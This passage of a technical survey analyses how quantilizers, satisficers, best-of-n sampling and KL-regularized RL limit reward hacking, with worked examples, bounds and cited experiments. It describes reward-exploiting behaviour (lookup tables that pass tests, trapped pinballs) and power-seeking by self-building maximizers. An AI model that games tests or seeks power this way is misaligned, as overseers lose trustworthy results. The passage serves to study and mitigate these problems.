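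The demonstrations were 901 human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. Carey ranked them by proxy reward and trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction q, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with one system that imitated all the demonstrations and another that used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

The maximizers exploited all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the leg leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The maximizers earned high proxy rewards but low true value, and the quantilizers did better in every game.

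The quantilizers compared less favorably with the imitator. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The Video Pinball result was the opposite of what the theory suggested, since it was the only game where the implicit reward had an upper limit, which gave quantilizing a guarantee.

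In Hopper, human attempts that leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the top-ranked demonstrations were mostly good ones. The worst-case theory doesn't account for this correlation. Hopper also had the most data. The top 1% contains about 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a system may not learn to play well from so few. Carey notes that the theorems apply to an ideal quantilizer, while a trained one only approximates its target distribution.

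### Random choice among corrupt states

Everitt and colleagues derived a guarantee for agents that may observe false rewards in some states. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random and stays there. Let f be the largest fraction of states that can be corrupt. They assume that high rewards are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of states qualify. At most f/(1 − δ) of the qualifying states are then corrupt. If the corrupt ones are worth nothing and the others are worth δ, the expected true reward per step is at least

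δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

A higher threshold makes each good state more valuable but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees (1 − √f)². This gives the 6% maximum loss for f = 0.1%, but the maximum loss rises to 19% for f = 1% and 53% for f = 10%.

They also ran a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. The other tiles were worth 0.1. If we count tiles, ρ therefore equals the number of goal tiles. The table compares the average true reward in the simulation with the value of picking uniformly at random among the high-reward tiles. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method that tries to maximize observed reward.

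| Goal tiles | Even random pick | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

Extra goal tiles greatly helped the quantilizing agents but not Q-learning, which stayed on the corrupt tile almost all the time. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizers performed close to a random pick among the qualifying tiles. The agent with the higher threshold did much worse when there was only one goal tile, although both thresholds admit the same tiles. This shows that an agent may not choose evenly among qualifying states in practice. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when each agent settles on either a good tile or a worthless one.

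Choosing at random helps only because exploits tend to have the highest scores. Everitt and colleagues point out that random choice would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were randomly distributed. In the boat-racing game, circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so they expect a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the score and choose from a large range of winning strategies.

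### Satisficers have a threshold but no choice rule

Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people and animals make decisions. They rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. A satisficing AI accepts any output that scores at least some threshold t, so it also needs a rule for choosing among those outputs.

A satisficer could draw from the base distribution and accept the first output that reaches t. It is then a quantilizer with q = g + e, and its exploit probability is again 1/(1 + ρ).

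Other rules can give very different results with the same threshold. One such rule is to return the shortest program that passes the tests. In the C compiler task described earlier, the lookup table was less than half as long as the agent's genuine but incomplete compiler. If the exploits in Task A are also shorter than the good solutions, a thorough search for the shortest passing program always returns an exploit, despite the high ratio. A rule that favors the program that is easiest to write could fail in the same way. Returning the highest-scoring acceptable output also satisfies the threshold, but this is maximization.

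Even a satisficer that chooses at random behaves differently from a quantilizer when a task is harder than expected. Suppose good solutions in Task A fall from one in 100 to one in a million, while exploits stay at one in 100,000. The satisficer keeps sampling until something passes, and 10 times out of 11 that is an exploit. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns an exploit at most 0.1% of the time. It also almost never succeeds, but most of its failures have low scores that the developer can see.

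### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2011 that satisficers may turn into maximizers. A maximizer for the same goal is likely to reach the satisficer's threshold, so building one is an acceptable action for a satisficer that can rewrite itself or build another system. A satisficer need not prefer this action, but its decision rule gives it no reason to avoid it. If building a maximizer is the easiest way to reach the threshold, a satisficer that takes the easiest acceptable action will build one.

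MIRI replies that maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer limits the probability of each action, including handing its decisions over to a maximizer. If that action has a probability of one in a billion under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it with a probability of at most one in ten million.

That reply works only if delegation is rare in the base distribution. Engineers routinely give problems to optimization software, and a system that imitates them might do so too. The bound would still hold, but it would offer little protection, because an action with a base probability of 5% could become certain at q = 0.05.

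### Counting the options that lead to power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a different reason to doubt that mild methods are safe. They call a decision rule retargetable if changing the agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, can redirect the rule from one set of outcomes to another. They ask which outcomes an agent with such a rule tends to choose across many utility functions.

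One of their examples uses the video game Pac-Man, where the agent can end up dead, with an apple or with a cherry. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. In each case, the agent is a satisficer that chooses uniformly at random among outcomes worth at least 3. In the two cases where death is worth 0, the agent always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both qualify, so it survives half the time. It is never more likely to die than to survive, because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

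The general theorem compares a small set of options with a larger one that contains n copies of it. For any utility function, at least n times as many ways of reassigning its values among the outcomes make the agent favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers, and even for agents that minimize utility. An agent that stays active and keeps its resources can usually reach more outcomes, so they conclude that such decision rules tend to seek power.

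This result relies on counting options equally, because the satisficer chooses uniformly among the acceptable options and the quantilizer has a uniform base distribution. Suppose one honest plan and 1,000 plans that involve seizing extra resources all reach the threshold. A uniform satisficer seizes resources 99.9% of the time. But if the base distribution imitates people, it might give the honest plan a probability of 1% and the other 1,000 plans a combined probability of 0.001%. A quantilizer that keeps all of these plans then seizes resources only about 0.1% of the time, as in Task A.

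The theorem also gives equal weight to every reassignment of values, whereas developers choose goals for particular reasons, so it does not give the probability that a given system will seek power. It does show that a modest threshold cannot replace a good base distribution.

### Setting an upper limit as well

Some newer methods use thresholds without sampling evenly above them. In 2025, Mohamad Chehade and colleagues proposed a form of satisficing for language models that maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. This prevents the model from giving up too much measured harmlessness to gain helpfulness. But the method still maximizes the helpfulness reward, so it does not protect against exploits in that reward.

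Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed aspiration-based designs, in which the agent aims for a target range instead of maximizing the main goal. The user specifies this range for the expected result, such as a room temperature between 20 and 22 degrees. At each step, the agent considers only actions that keep the target within reach, then adjusts the target for the next step. Usually many actions qualify, so the agent can choose among them at random or by safety criteria, such as having little effect on its surroundings.

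Unlike a satisficer's threshold, a target range also rules out results that are too high. In Task A, if every exploit outscores every good solution, an upper limit between the two groups would remove all the exploits. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* similarly suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile and skipping the top 5%. Another commenter doubted that this would help much because they expected bad actions in the lower range too. An upper limit also cannot separate outputs with equal scores, such as a lookup table and a genuine compiler that both pass every visible test.

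## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It needs no extra training and works with almost any model. Liu and colleagues point out that the reward model only reranks finished outputs. The only setting is n. A larger n makes the batch more likely to contain a good solution, but also more likely to contain an exploit.

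### A rough quantilizer

Best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the n draws. An output with base probability p(x) appears n × p(x) times on average, so the chance of returning it is at most n × p(x). Best-of-n therefore amplifies the probability of any output by at most a factor of n, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. As with the quantilizer, the expected hidden cost is at most n times the base cost, and the probability of an exploit is at most n × e.

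Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two outputs have the same score. Let F(x) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than x with probability F(x)^n, and all of them score lower with probability F⁻(x)^n. Best-of-n therefore returns x with probability

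F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n

With n = 100, outputs at the very top of the ranking become about 100 times as likely. Those at the 99th percentile become about 37 times as likely, and those at the 95th percentile become less likely than before. Best-of-100 returns an output from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, which a quantilizer with q = 0.01 never does. But best-of-100 draws only 100 outputs, while the batch quantilizer described earlier draws 1,000 to get the same 100-fold limit.

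The gains in proxy rank from drawing more samples diminish quickly. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected output scores higher on the proxy than a fresh sample from the base distribution with probability at most n/(n + 1). Going from 100 samples to 1,000 raises this limit from 99.0% to 99.9%, but it can make a rare exploit ten times as likely.

### KL divergence

Researchers often use a simple formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution:

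KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound in general, but it is exact if scores vary continuously, so that no single output has appreciable probability and ties never happen. For real models, it is nearly exact if n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition because a model rarely writes the same long text twice.

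The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence for short answers. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the proxy prefers yes, best-of-n can at most make yes certain, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for this by using the selected output's probability under the base model.

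Tied scores have the same effect. Suppose in Task A, where one output in 100 is a good solution and one in 100,000 is an exploit, all the high-scoring outputs tie and the system breaks ties at random. Best-of-n then moves at most 4.6 nats from the base distribution, because it can only discard the low-scoring outputs. The formula gives 10.5 nats for n = 100,000.

### When exploits have the highest scores

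The three-class model shows what the choice of n does to the chance of an exploit. The formulas below are elementary calculations from that model. Suppose every exploit outscores every good solution, and every good solution outscores every ordinary output. Best-of-n then returns an exploit whenever the batch contains at least one:

P(exploit) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

It returns a good solution if the batch contains no exploit and at least one good solution:

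P(good) = (1 − e)^n − (1 − e − g)^n

Otherwise it returns an ordinary output. In Task B, good solutions are as common as in Task A, but one output in 1,000 is an exploit.

| Samples, n | Task A: exploit | Task A: good solution | Task B: exploit | Task B: good solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% | 10% | 57% |
| 240 | 0.2% | 91% | 21% | 72% |
| 690 | 0.7% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
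| 1,000 | 1% | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 37% | 100% | 0% |

A batch is likely to contain a good solution once n exceeds about 1/g, which is 100 in both tasks. It is likely to contain an exploit once n reaches about 1/e, which is 100,000 in Task A and 1,000 in Task B. Best-of-n sampling is therefore both useful and safe only if n is above 1/g and well below 1/e. The upper end of this range is ρ (the good-to-exploit ratio) times the lower end, so the range is wide only if ρ is large. If ρ is 1 or less, no such range exists.

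### The best n and the best success rate

When g and e are small, P(good) is close to exp(−en) − exp(−(e + g)n). Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of samples:

n* ≈ ln(1 + ρ)/g

This is about 690 for Task A and 240 for Task B. Substituting it back gives the highest success rate that best-of-n can reach:

P(good) ≈ (1 + ρ)^(−1/ρ) × ρ/(1 + ρ)

The best success rate depends on the densities g and e only through their ratio. If good solutions and exploits become rarer in proportion, a developer has to draw more samples, but the best success rate stays the same.

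| Ratio, ρ | Good solution | Exploit | Ordinary output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Even with the best n, Task B ends in an exploit about once in five attempts. Under the same ordering, a quantilizer that keeps exactly the high-scoring outputs produces 91% good solutions and 9% exploits. It gives no extra weight to higher scores among the outputs it keeps, while best-of-n favors the top of the range, where the exploits are.

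The n with the highest success rate may still be too risky. Suppose a developer accepts an exploit probability of at most 1%. In Task A, the best n already meets that limit. In Task B, the limit allows only 10 samples, which find a good solution about 9% of the time. More generally, if the limit α is below the exploit probability at the best n, the success rate cannot exceed (1 − α) − (1 − α)^(1+ρ). This bound again depends on the task only through ρ.

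Harm changes the best n as well. If a good solution is worth 1 and an exploit does harm c, the expected payoff is highest at

n ≈ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 + c))/g

This is positive only if ρ is greater than c, the same condition as for a random high-scoring output. With c = 5, the best n for Task B falls from 240 to about 60, and drawing 240 samples would lose value on average.

### Ties and overlapping scores

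The calculations so far assume the worst ordering. A test suite often gives exploits and good solutions the same top score. If the system breaks ties at random, best-of-n amounts to submitting a random accepted output, as in Iyengar's formula. The chance of submitting an exploit then rises with n but levels off at e/(g + e), which is 0.1% for Task A and 9% for Task B. The success rate never falls as n increases.

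If every good solution outscores every exploit, the exploit probability in Task B peaks at about 3.5% near n = 95 and then falls towards zero.

Reward models usually give correct and incorrect answers overlapping scores. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study questions with checkable answers, where best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. With very many samples, average scores hardly matter, and the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers have more extreme high scores.

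If both classes have bell-shaped score distributions, accuracy rises and later falls when correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the larger spread. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Here μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If σ_c is 1 and σ_w is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples when μ_c exceeds μ_w by 1, and near 3,000 when it exceeds μ_w by 2. A modest improvement in the reward model can greatly increase the number of samples needed to reach the crossover. The formula gives the scale of the crossover, not the exact best n.

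Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score existing sets of 10,000 answers, one set for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher mean scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had higher variance. Yano and colleagues take this as evidence that such reversals are frequent. The inference relies on the scores being roughly bell-shaped, because very low scores also increase the variance but don't harm best-of-n.

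### How errors in the proxy limit best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drop the three classes and allow any pattern of errors in the proxy. They bound regret, which is how far the expected true value falls short of an ideal policy's, using two quantities. The error ε² is the average squared difference between proxy reward and true value over the base distribution. The coverage C is the ratio of an output's probability under the ideal policy to its base probability, averaged over the ideal policy's outputs. C is large when the base distribution rarely produces the outputs that the ideal policy prefers.

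With rewards between 0 and R, and once n is at least a constant times C ln(R/ε), the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R × C × ln(R/ε)/n + √(n × ε²)

As n grows, the first term falls because the batch is more likely to contain an output as good as one from the ideal policy. The second term rises because a larger batch is also more likely to include the rare outputs where the proxy is least reliable.

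In the three-class model, C is 1/g if the ideal policy draws a random good solution. ε² is about e if the proxy scores both good solutions and exploits at about 1, with exploits very slightly higher, and is accurate for everything except exploits. The bound's first term is therefore small only when n is well above 1/g, and its second only when n is well below 1/e. This is the same safe range as before, but the bound is more pessimistic. At n = 690 in Task A, √(ne) is 8%, while the actual exploit probability is 0.7%.

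The best n under this bound gives a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general. For any n, they construct tasks on which the regret is at least about √(n × ε²), and others on which it is at least about ε^(2/3), even when coverage is good. They also show that no method can guarantee a regret below one quarter of √(C × ε²), which is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001, so best-of-n may have ten times more regret than necessary, apart from constants. Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, achieves regret proportional to ε by penalizing the selection of rare outputs separately from the choice of n.

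Best-of-n reaches the better rate, up to a logarithm, if no output is much more likely under the ideal policy than under the base distribution. In the three-class model, the ideal policy makes every good solution 1/g times as likely, so this condition holds whenever g is not tiny. Apart from the logarithm, the best guarantee is then proportional to √(e/g), or 1/√ρ, so the ratio of good solutions to exploits limits it even though exploits are not an explicit part of the analysis.

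These are worst-case results. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that real reward models may make less damaging errors than the theory allows, and that a selection method can take advantage of this.

Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n with n = 8,192 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to single samples from the same model. It lists the reward models from the weakest at the top to the largest at the bottom.

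| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini | Phi-3-Small | Llama-3-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −6% | −3% | −4% | −12% |
| Gemma-RM | +4% | +1% | +11% | +22% |
| Llama-RM | +12% | +6% | +27% | +58% |
| Armo-RM | +13% | +6% | +30% | +64% |

Within each column, the base distribution and n are the same, so only the proxy differs. Using OASST to select among thousands of answers gave lower accuracy than taking the first answer, although it had improved accuracy at smaller n. With the two largest reward models, the same amount of selection helped every model. An n that is safe with one proxy can therefore be harmful with another.

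### A bound that stays finite

The second term of Huang and colleagues' bound grows without limit as n increases. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive one that does not. With ε_max for the largest error the proxy makes on any output, the regret is at most

ε_max × (√C₁ + √C₂) + R × √(2 ln(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n))

C₁ is 1 divided by the base probability of the outputs with the highest proxy reward, and C₂ is 1 divided by the base probability of those with the highest true value. If exploits have the highest proxy reward, C₁ is 1/e and C₂ is 1/g. The second term then becomes small once n is far above 1/e, when best-of-n almost always returns an exploit.

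The bound is finite, but it depends on the proxy's largest error instead of its average error. In Task B, √C₁ + √C₂ is about 42, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the proxy is accurate to within about 0.024 on every output, and any real exploit involves a larger error than that. The result is useful for a proxy with small errors everywhere, while Huang and colleagues' bound also covers a proxy with rare, large errors, provided n stays small enough.

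### One peak or several

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how true value changes as n increases. They compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth. The more outputs there are to choose from, the more likely the chosen one is to have an inflated score.

The analysis replaces each proxy reward with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest-scoring outputs to 1 for the highest. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The rank of the highest-scoring of n draws has density n × u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The expected true value of that output is the average of the true value at each rank, weighted by this density.

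Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes for how true value changes as n grows. Under monotonic improvement it keeps rising, and under reward hacking it rises and then falls. Under reward grokking it falls and then rises, which can happen when exploits outscore decent ordinary outputs but good solutions outscore both. Under immediate decline, any selection lowers it. They prove that if the true reward is bounded, true value always follows one of these patterns, with at most one turning point.

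Expected true value can fall as n increases and then rise above its earlier peak. Suppose the true value is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.8 and for ranks above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true value is then 0.8^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n. It rises from 0.30 at n = 1 to 0.39 at n = 2, falls to about 0.03 at n = 25 and then climbs to 0.99 at n = 5,000. A developer who stopped increasing n at the first decline would miss the later rise.

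Expected true value does have a single peak as n grows if true value rises with proxy rank up to some point and falls after it. The three-class model with exploits on top meets this condition, and its only peak is at ln(1 + ρ)/g. Khalaf and colleagues give a smooth example, in which true value is highest at the 92nd percentile of proxy reward and drops to zero at the top. If the best possible output is worth 1, the expected true value in their example rises from 0.19 for a single sample to 0.68 for 12 or 13 samples, then falls to 0.32 by 80.

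### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws n outputs, but it picks output i with probability proportional to exp(λr_i), where r_i is the proxy reward. If λ is 0, every output in the batch is equally likely to be picked, which is equivalent to drawing a single sample from the base distribution. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A developer can therefore draw a large batch without always taking the highest-scoring output.

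For rewards between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of

n/(1 + (n − 1) × exp(−λR))

This expression also limits the amplification. With λR = 2 and n = 100, the amplification is about 6.9 instead of 100, and it never exceeds exp(λR), or about 7.4, however many samples the system draws. In Task B, this keeps the exploit probability below 0.8% at any n, but it also limits the success rate to 7.4%.

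Larger values of λ can still help, because soft best-of-n takes into account how much scores differ, while ordinary best-of-n always picks the highest score, however small its lead. Suppose that in Task B exploits score 1, good solutions score 0.98 and ordinary outputs score 0. With λ = 10 and 10,000 samples, soft best-of-n returns a good solution about 89% of the time and an exploit about 11% of the time. Ordinary best-of-n would almost always return an exploit at that n, and even with the best choice of n it succeeds only 72% of the time. But if good solutions scored only 0.5, soft best-of-n with the same settings would return an exploit about 90% of the time.

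Aminian and colleagues tried soft best-of-n on the outputs of a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, with another language model judging true quality. With a weak reward model, quality declined at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. In their theory, ordinary best-of-n works better when the proxy is accurate, and an intermediate λ works better when it is not.

### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The mean μ can be adjusted continuously, whereas n in ordinary best-of-n must be a whole number. Best-of-Poisson also comes within about 0.007 nats of the smallest KL divergence possible for a given expected proxy rank.

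That efficiency offers little protection against rare exploits. If exploits have the top scores, best-of-Poisson avoids them with probability (1 − e) × exp(−μe). For Task B with an average batch of 240, this probability is 79%, the same as for best-of-240. The two methods use different distributions of batch sizes, but both select an exploit whenever the batch contains one.

### Choosing n with true-value labels

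Finding the best n requires some information about true value. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates the true value r(u) at each rank u, and solves for the n at which a further increase would bring no gain:

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The integral runs over ranks from 0 to 1. Similar conditions give the best λ for soft best-of-n and the best μ for best-of-Poisson. The developer needs to collect the labels only once, and they can come from, for example, a more expensive reward model or a language model acting as a judge.

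In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave 10% higher expected true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples.

A more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. An established reward model supplied the true scores. The proxies were much smaller models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. When true reward rose and then fell with more optimization, tuning n, μ or λ avoided the decline. Some proxies were misaligned with the true reward from the start, and for those it was best not to optimize at all.

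Labels help only if the labeled outputs include exploits. In Task A, a set of 12,600 outputs would contain no exploit 88% of the time. More samples would then appear only to help, and HedgeTune would select the largest n that the developer's budget allowed.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, it fits two bell curves to the proxy scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. If the lower-scoring curve is wider, the rule estimates the crossover point from the formula above and stops sampling once it has passed that point. With the reward model that produced the most reversals, the rule improved accuracy and reduced computation on problems where more samples lowered accuracy. It did not improve accuracy where more samples helped. Because it assumes that wrong answers score lower on average, the rule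 would misclassify a small group of exploits with uniformly high scores as correct answers.

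## KL-regularized reinforcement learning

KL-regularized reinforcement learning changes the model instead of selecting among its outputs. Its result depends on how far apart the scores are, not only on their order. It therefore matters how much an exploit outscores the good solutions, as well as how rare it is.

### How the penalty reshapes the base distribution

Training aims to maximize

E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖p)

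Here p is the base distribution, π is the trained model's distribution, r(x) is the proxy reward of output x, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. According to Liu and colleagues, p is typically a model already trained to imitate human-written answers.

To find the best π, write both terms as sums over outputs and require the probabilities to add up to 1. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, setting the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero gives

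r(x) − β(ln(π(x)/p(x)) + 1) + c = 0

where c is a constant that comes from the requirement on the total. Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β)/Z

where Z is the sum of p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs. The objective is concave, so this is its maximum. Each additional β of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 2.7. With a very large β the model stays at the base distribution, and as β approaches zero it becomes a full maximizer. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

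Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to the 2000s and notes that the optimum exists only if Z is finite. Z is always finite when rewards have an upper limit, but it can be infinite if extreme rewards are too common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then earn unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true value.

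*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The base distribution is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence for output x. With a lower β, the same proxy reward counts as stronger evidence.

### When exploits overtake good solutions

Suppose all good solutions have the same proxy reward and every exploit scores higher by Δ. Dividing the total probability of the exploits by that of the good solutions cancels Z and leaves

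P(exploit)/P(good) = (1/ρ) × exp(Δ/β)

In Korbak and colleagues' terms, 1/ρ is the prior odds of an exploit and exp(Δ/β) is the evidence for it. If ρ is above 1, exploits outnumber good solutions once

β < Δ/ln ρ

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) uses the same threshold in a simple model where every output is either good or bad and a judge overrates the bad ones. If one output in 1,000 is bad, with a true value of −1 and a judged value of 1, the judge's mean squared error over ordinary samples is only 0.004. Yet bad outputs become the majority once β falls below about 0.14.

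Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of ρ, large increases in ρ add only modest protection. Raising ρ from 10 to 1,000 makes exploits a hundred times rarer relative to good solutions but only triples the reward advantage that is tolerable at a given β.

The standard assumption for a reward model trained on human comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu and colleagues describe. Under this assumption, a reward gap of Δ corresponds to odds of exp(Δ) that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. If an exploit scores 0.5 higher than a good solution, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the exploit 62% of the time. With β = 0.15, this modest error multiplies the exploit's probability relative to the good solution by 28. A gap of 2, or a predicted preference of 88%, multiplies it by about 600,000.

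### Task A with different exploit rewards

In Task A, one output in 100 is a good solution and one in 100,000 is an exploit, so ρ is 1,000. Ordinary outputs get a reward of 0 and good solutions get a reward of 1. The table shows the ideal optimum for different exploit rewards, first at β = 0.15 and then at whichever β produces the most good solutions.

| Exploit's reward | Good, β = 0.15 | Exploit, β = 0.15 | Exploits dominate below β = | Most good solutions at any β |
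|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 89% | 0.2% | 0.014 | 99.6% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 2% | 0.072 | 92% |
| 2 | 52% | 41% | 0.145 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.29 | 20% |

Exploits are equally rare in every row. At β = 0.15, an exploit worth 1.5 is a tolerable risk, but one worth 3 accounts for almost all outputs. Changing β cannot solve the problem in the last row. Even at the best setting, about 0.28, 20% of outputs are good solutions, 27% are exploits and the rest are ordinary.

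This happens because β must fall between two bounds. It must be below about 1/ln(1/g), or 0.22, for good solutions to overtake ordinary outputs, and above Δ/ln ρ to keep exploits from overtaking good solutions. Both are possible only if Δ is less than ln ρ/ln(1/g), which is 1.5 in Task A and 0.5 in Task B, where exploits are a hundred times as common. An exploit worth 1.5 has a Δ of 0.5, right at Task B's limit, so no β yields more than 35% good solutions there.

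Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling use only the ranking of outputs, so they would treat all four rows of the table identically. A quantilizer that keeps exactly the high-scoring outputs in Task A returns 99.9% good solutions whether the exploit scores 1.1, 3 or a million. Ignoring the size of the exploit's lead can also be a disadvantage. Best-of-n with 100,000 samples returns an exploit 63% of the time even if the exploit scores only slightly higher than a good solution, while KL-regularized training would barely distinguish the two.

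A developer usually does not know Δ, because it depends on exploits that nobody has found yet. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ran into this problem with a constant KL penalty on a language model. Once the model discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible by comparison. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the model never learned anything.

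### Rewards that only record pass or fail

If a test suite gives every passing program the same reward, Δ is zero and the odds of an exploit against a good solution stay at 1/ρ for every β. Lowering β then only reduces the share of failing programs, and the ideal optimum approaches a random draw from the base model's passing programs. In Task A, such a draw returns an exploit once in 1,001 times.

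Real training may not reach that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, training tends to concentrate on a few passing outputs, because a network can easily learn to repeat one valid answer but may be unable to represent the whole distribution of valid answers. This collapse lowers the reward only slightly, and a weak penalty does not prevent it.

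Without a KL penalty, which passing output is most common at the start matters more than the ratio ρ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. In their model, training without a KL penalty eventually settles on the correct answer type that was most common at the start. If a verifier cannot tell an exploit from a correct answer, training should settle on whichever type was most common, even if it is an exploit. Suppose Task A has 10,000 different good programs, each with a probability of one in a million, and a single exploit with a probability of one in 100,000. Training would settle on the exploit because it is the most common passing program, even though ρ is 1,000.

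### What a KL budget guarantees

Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note. This gives a guarantee that does not depend on Δ. Suppose the divergence from the base distribution is at most K, and let a be the probability of an exploit after training. Sorting outputs into exploits and everything else cannot increase the divergence, so

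a × ln(a/e) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − e)) ≤ K

Here e is the exploit density. The terms a × ln a and (1 − a) × ln(1 − a) add up to at least −ln 2, a value they reach when a is one half. The term −(1 − a) × ln(1 − e) is never negative, so we can drop it. What remains is a × ln(1/e) − ln 2 ≤ K, and therefore

P(exploit) ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/e)

A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = exp(−K), so its exploit probability is at most e × exp(K). The table compares the two guarantees for a divergence limit of 1 nat.

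| Exploit density, e | Any method within 1 nat | Quantilizer at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Task B) | 25% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 (Task A) | 15% | 0.003% |
| 1 in a billion | 8% | 3 in a billion |

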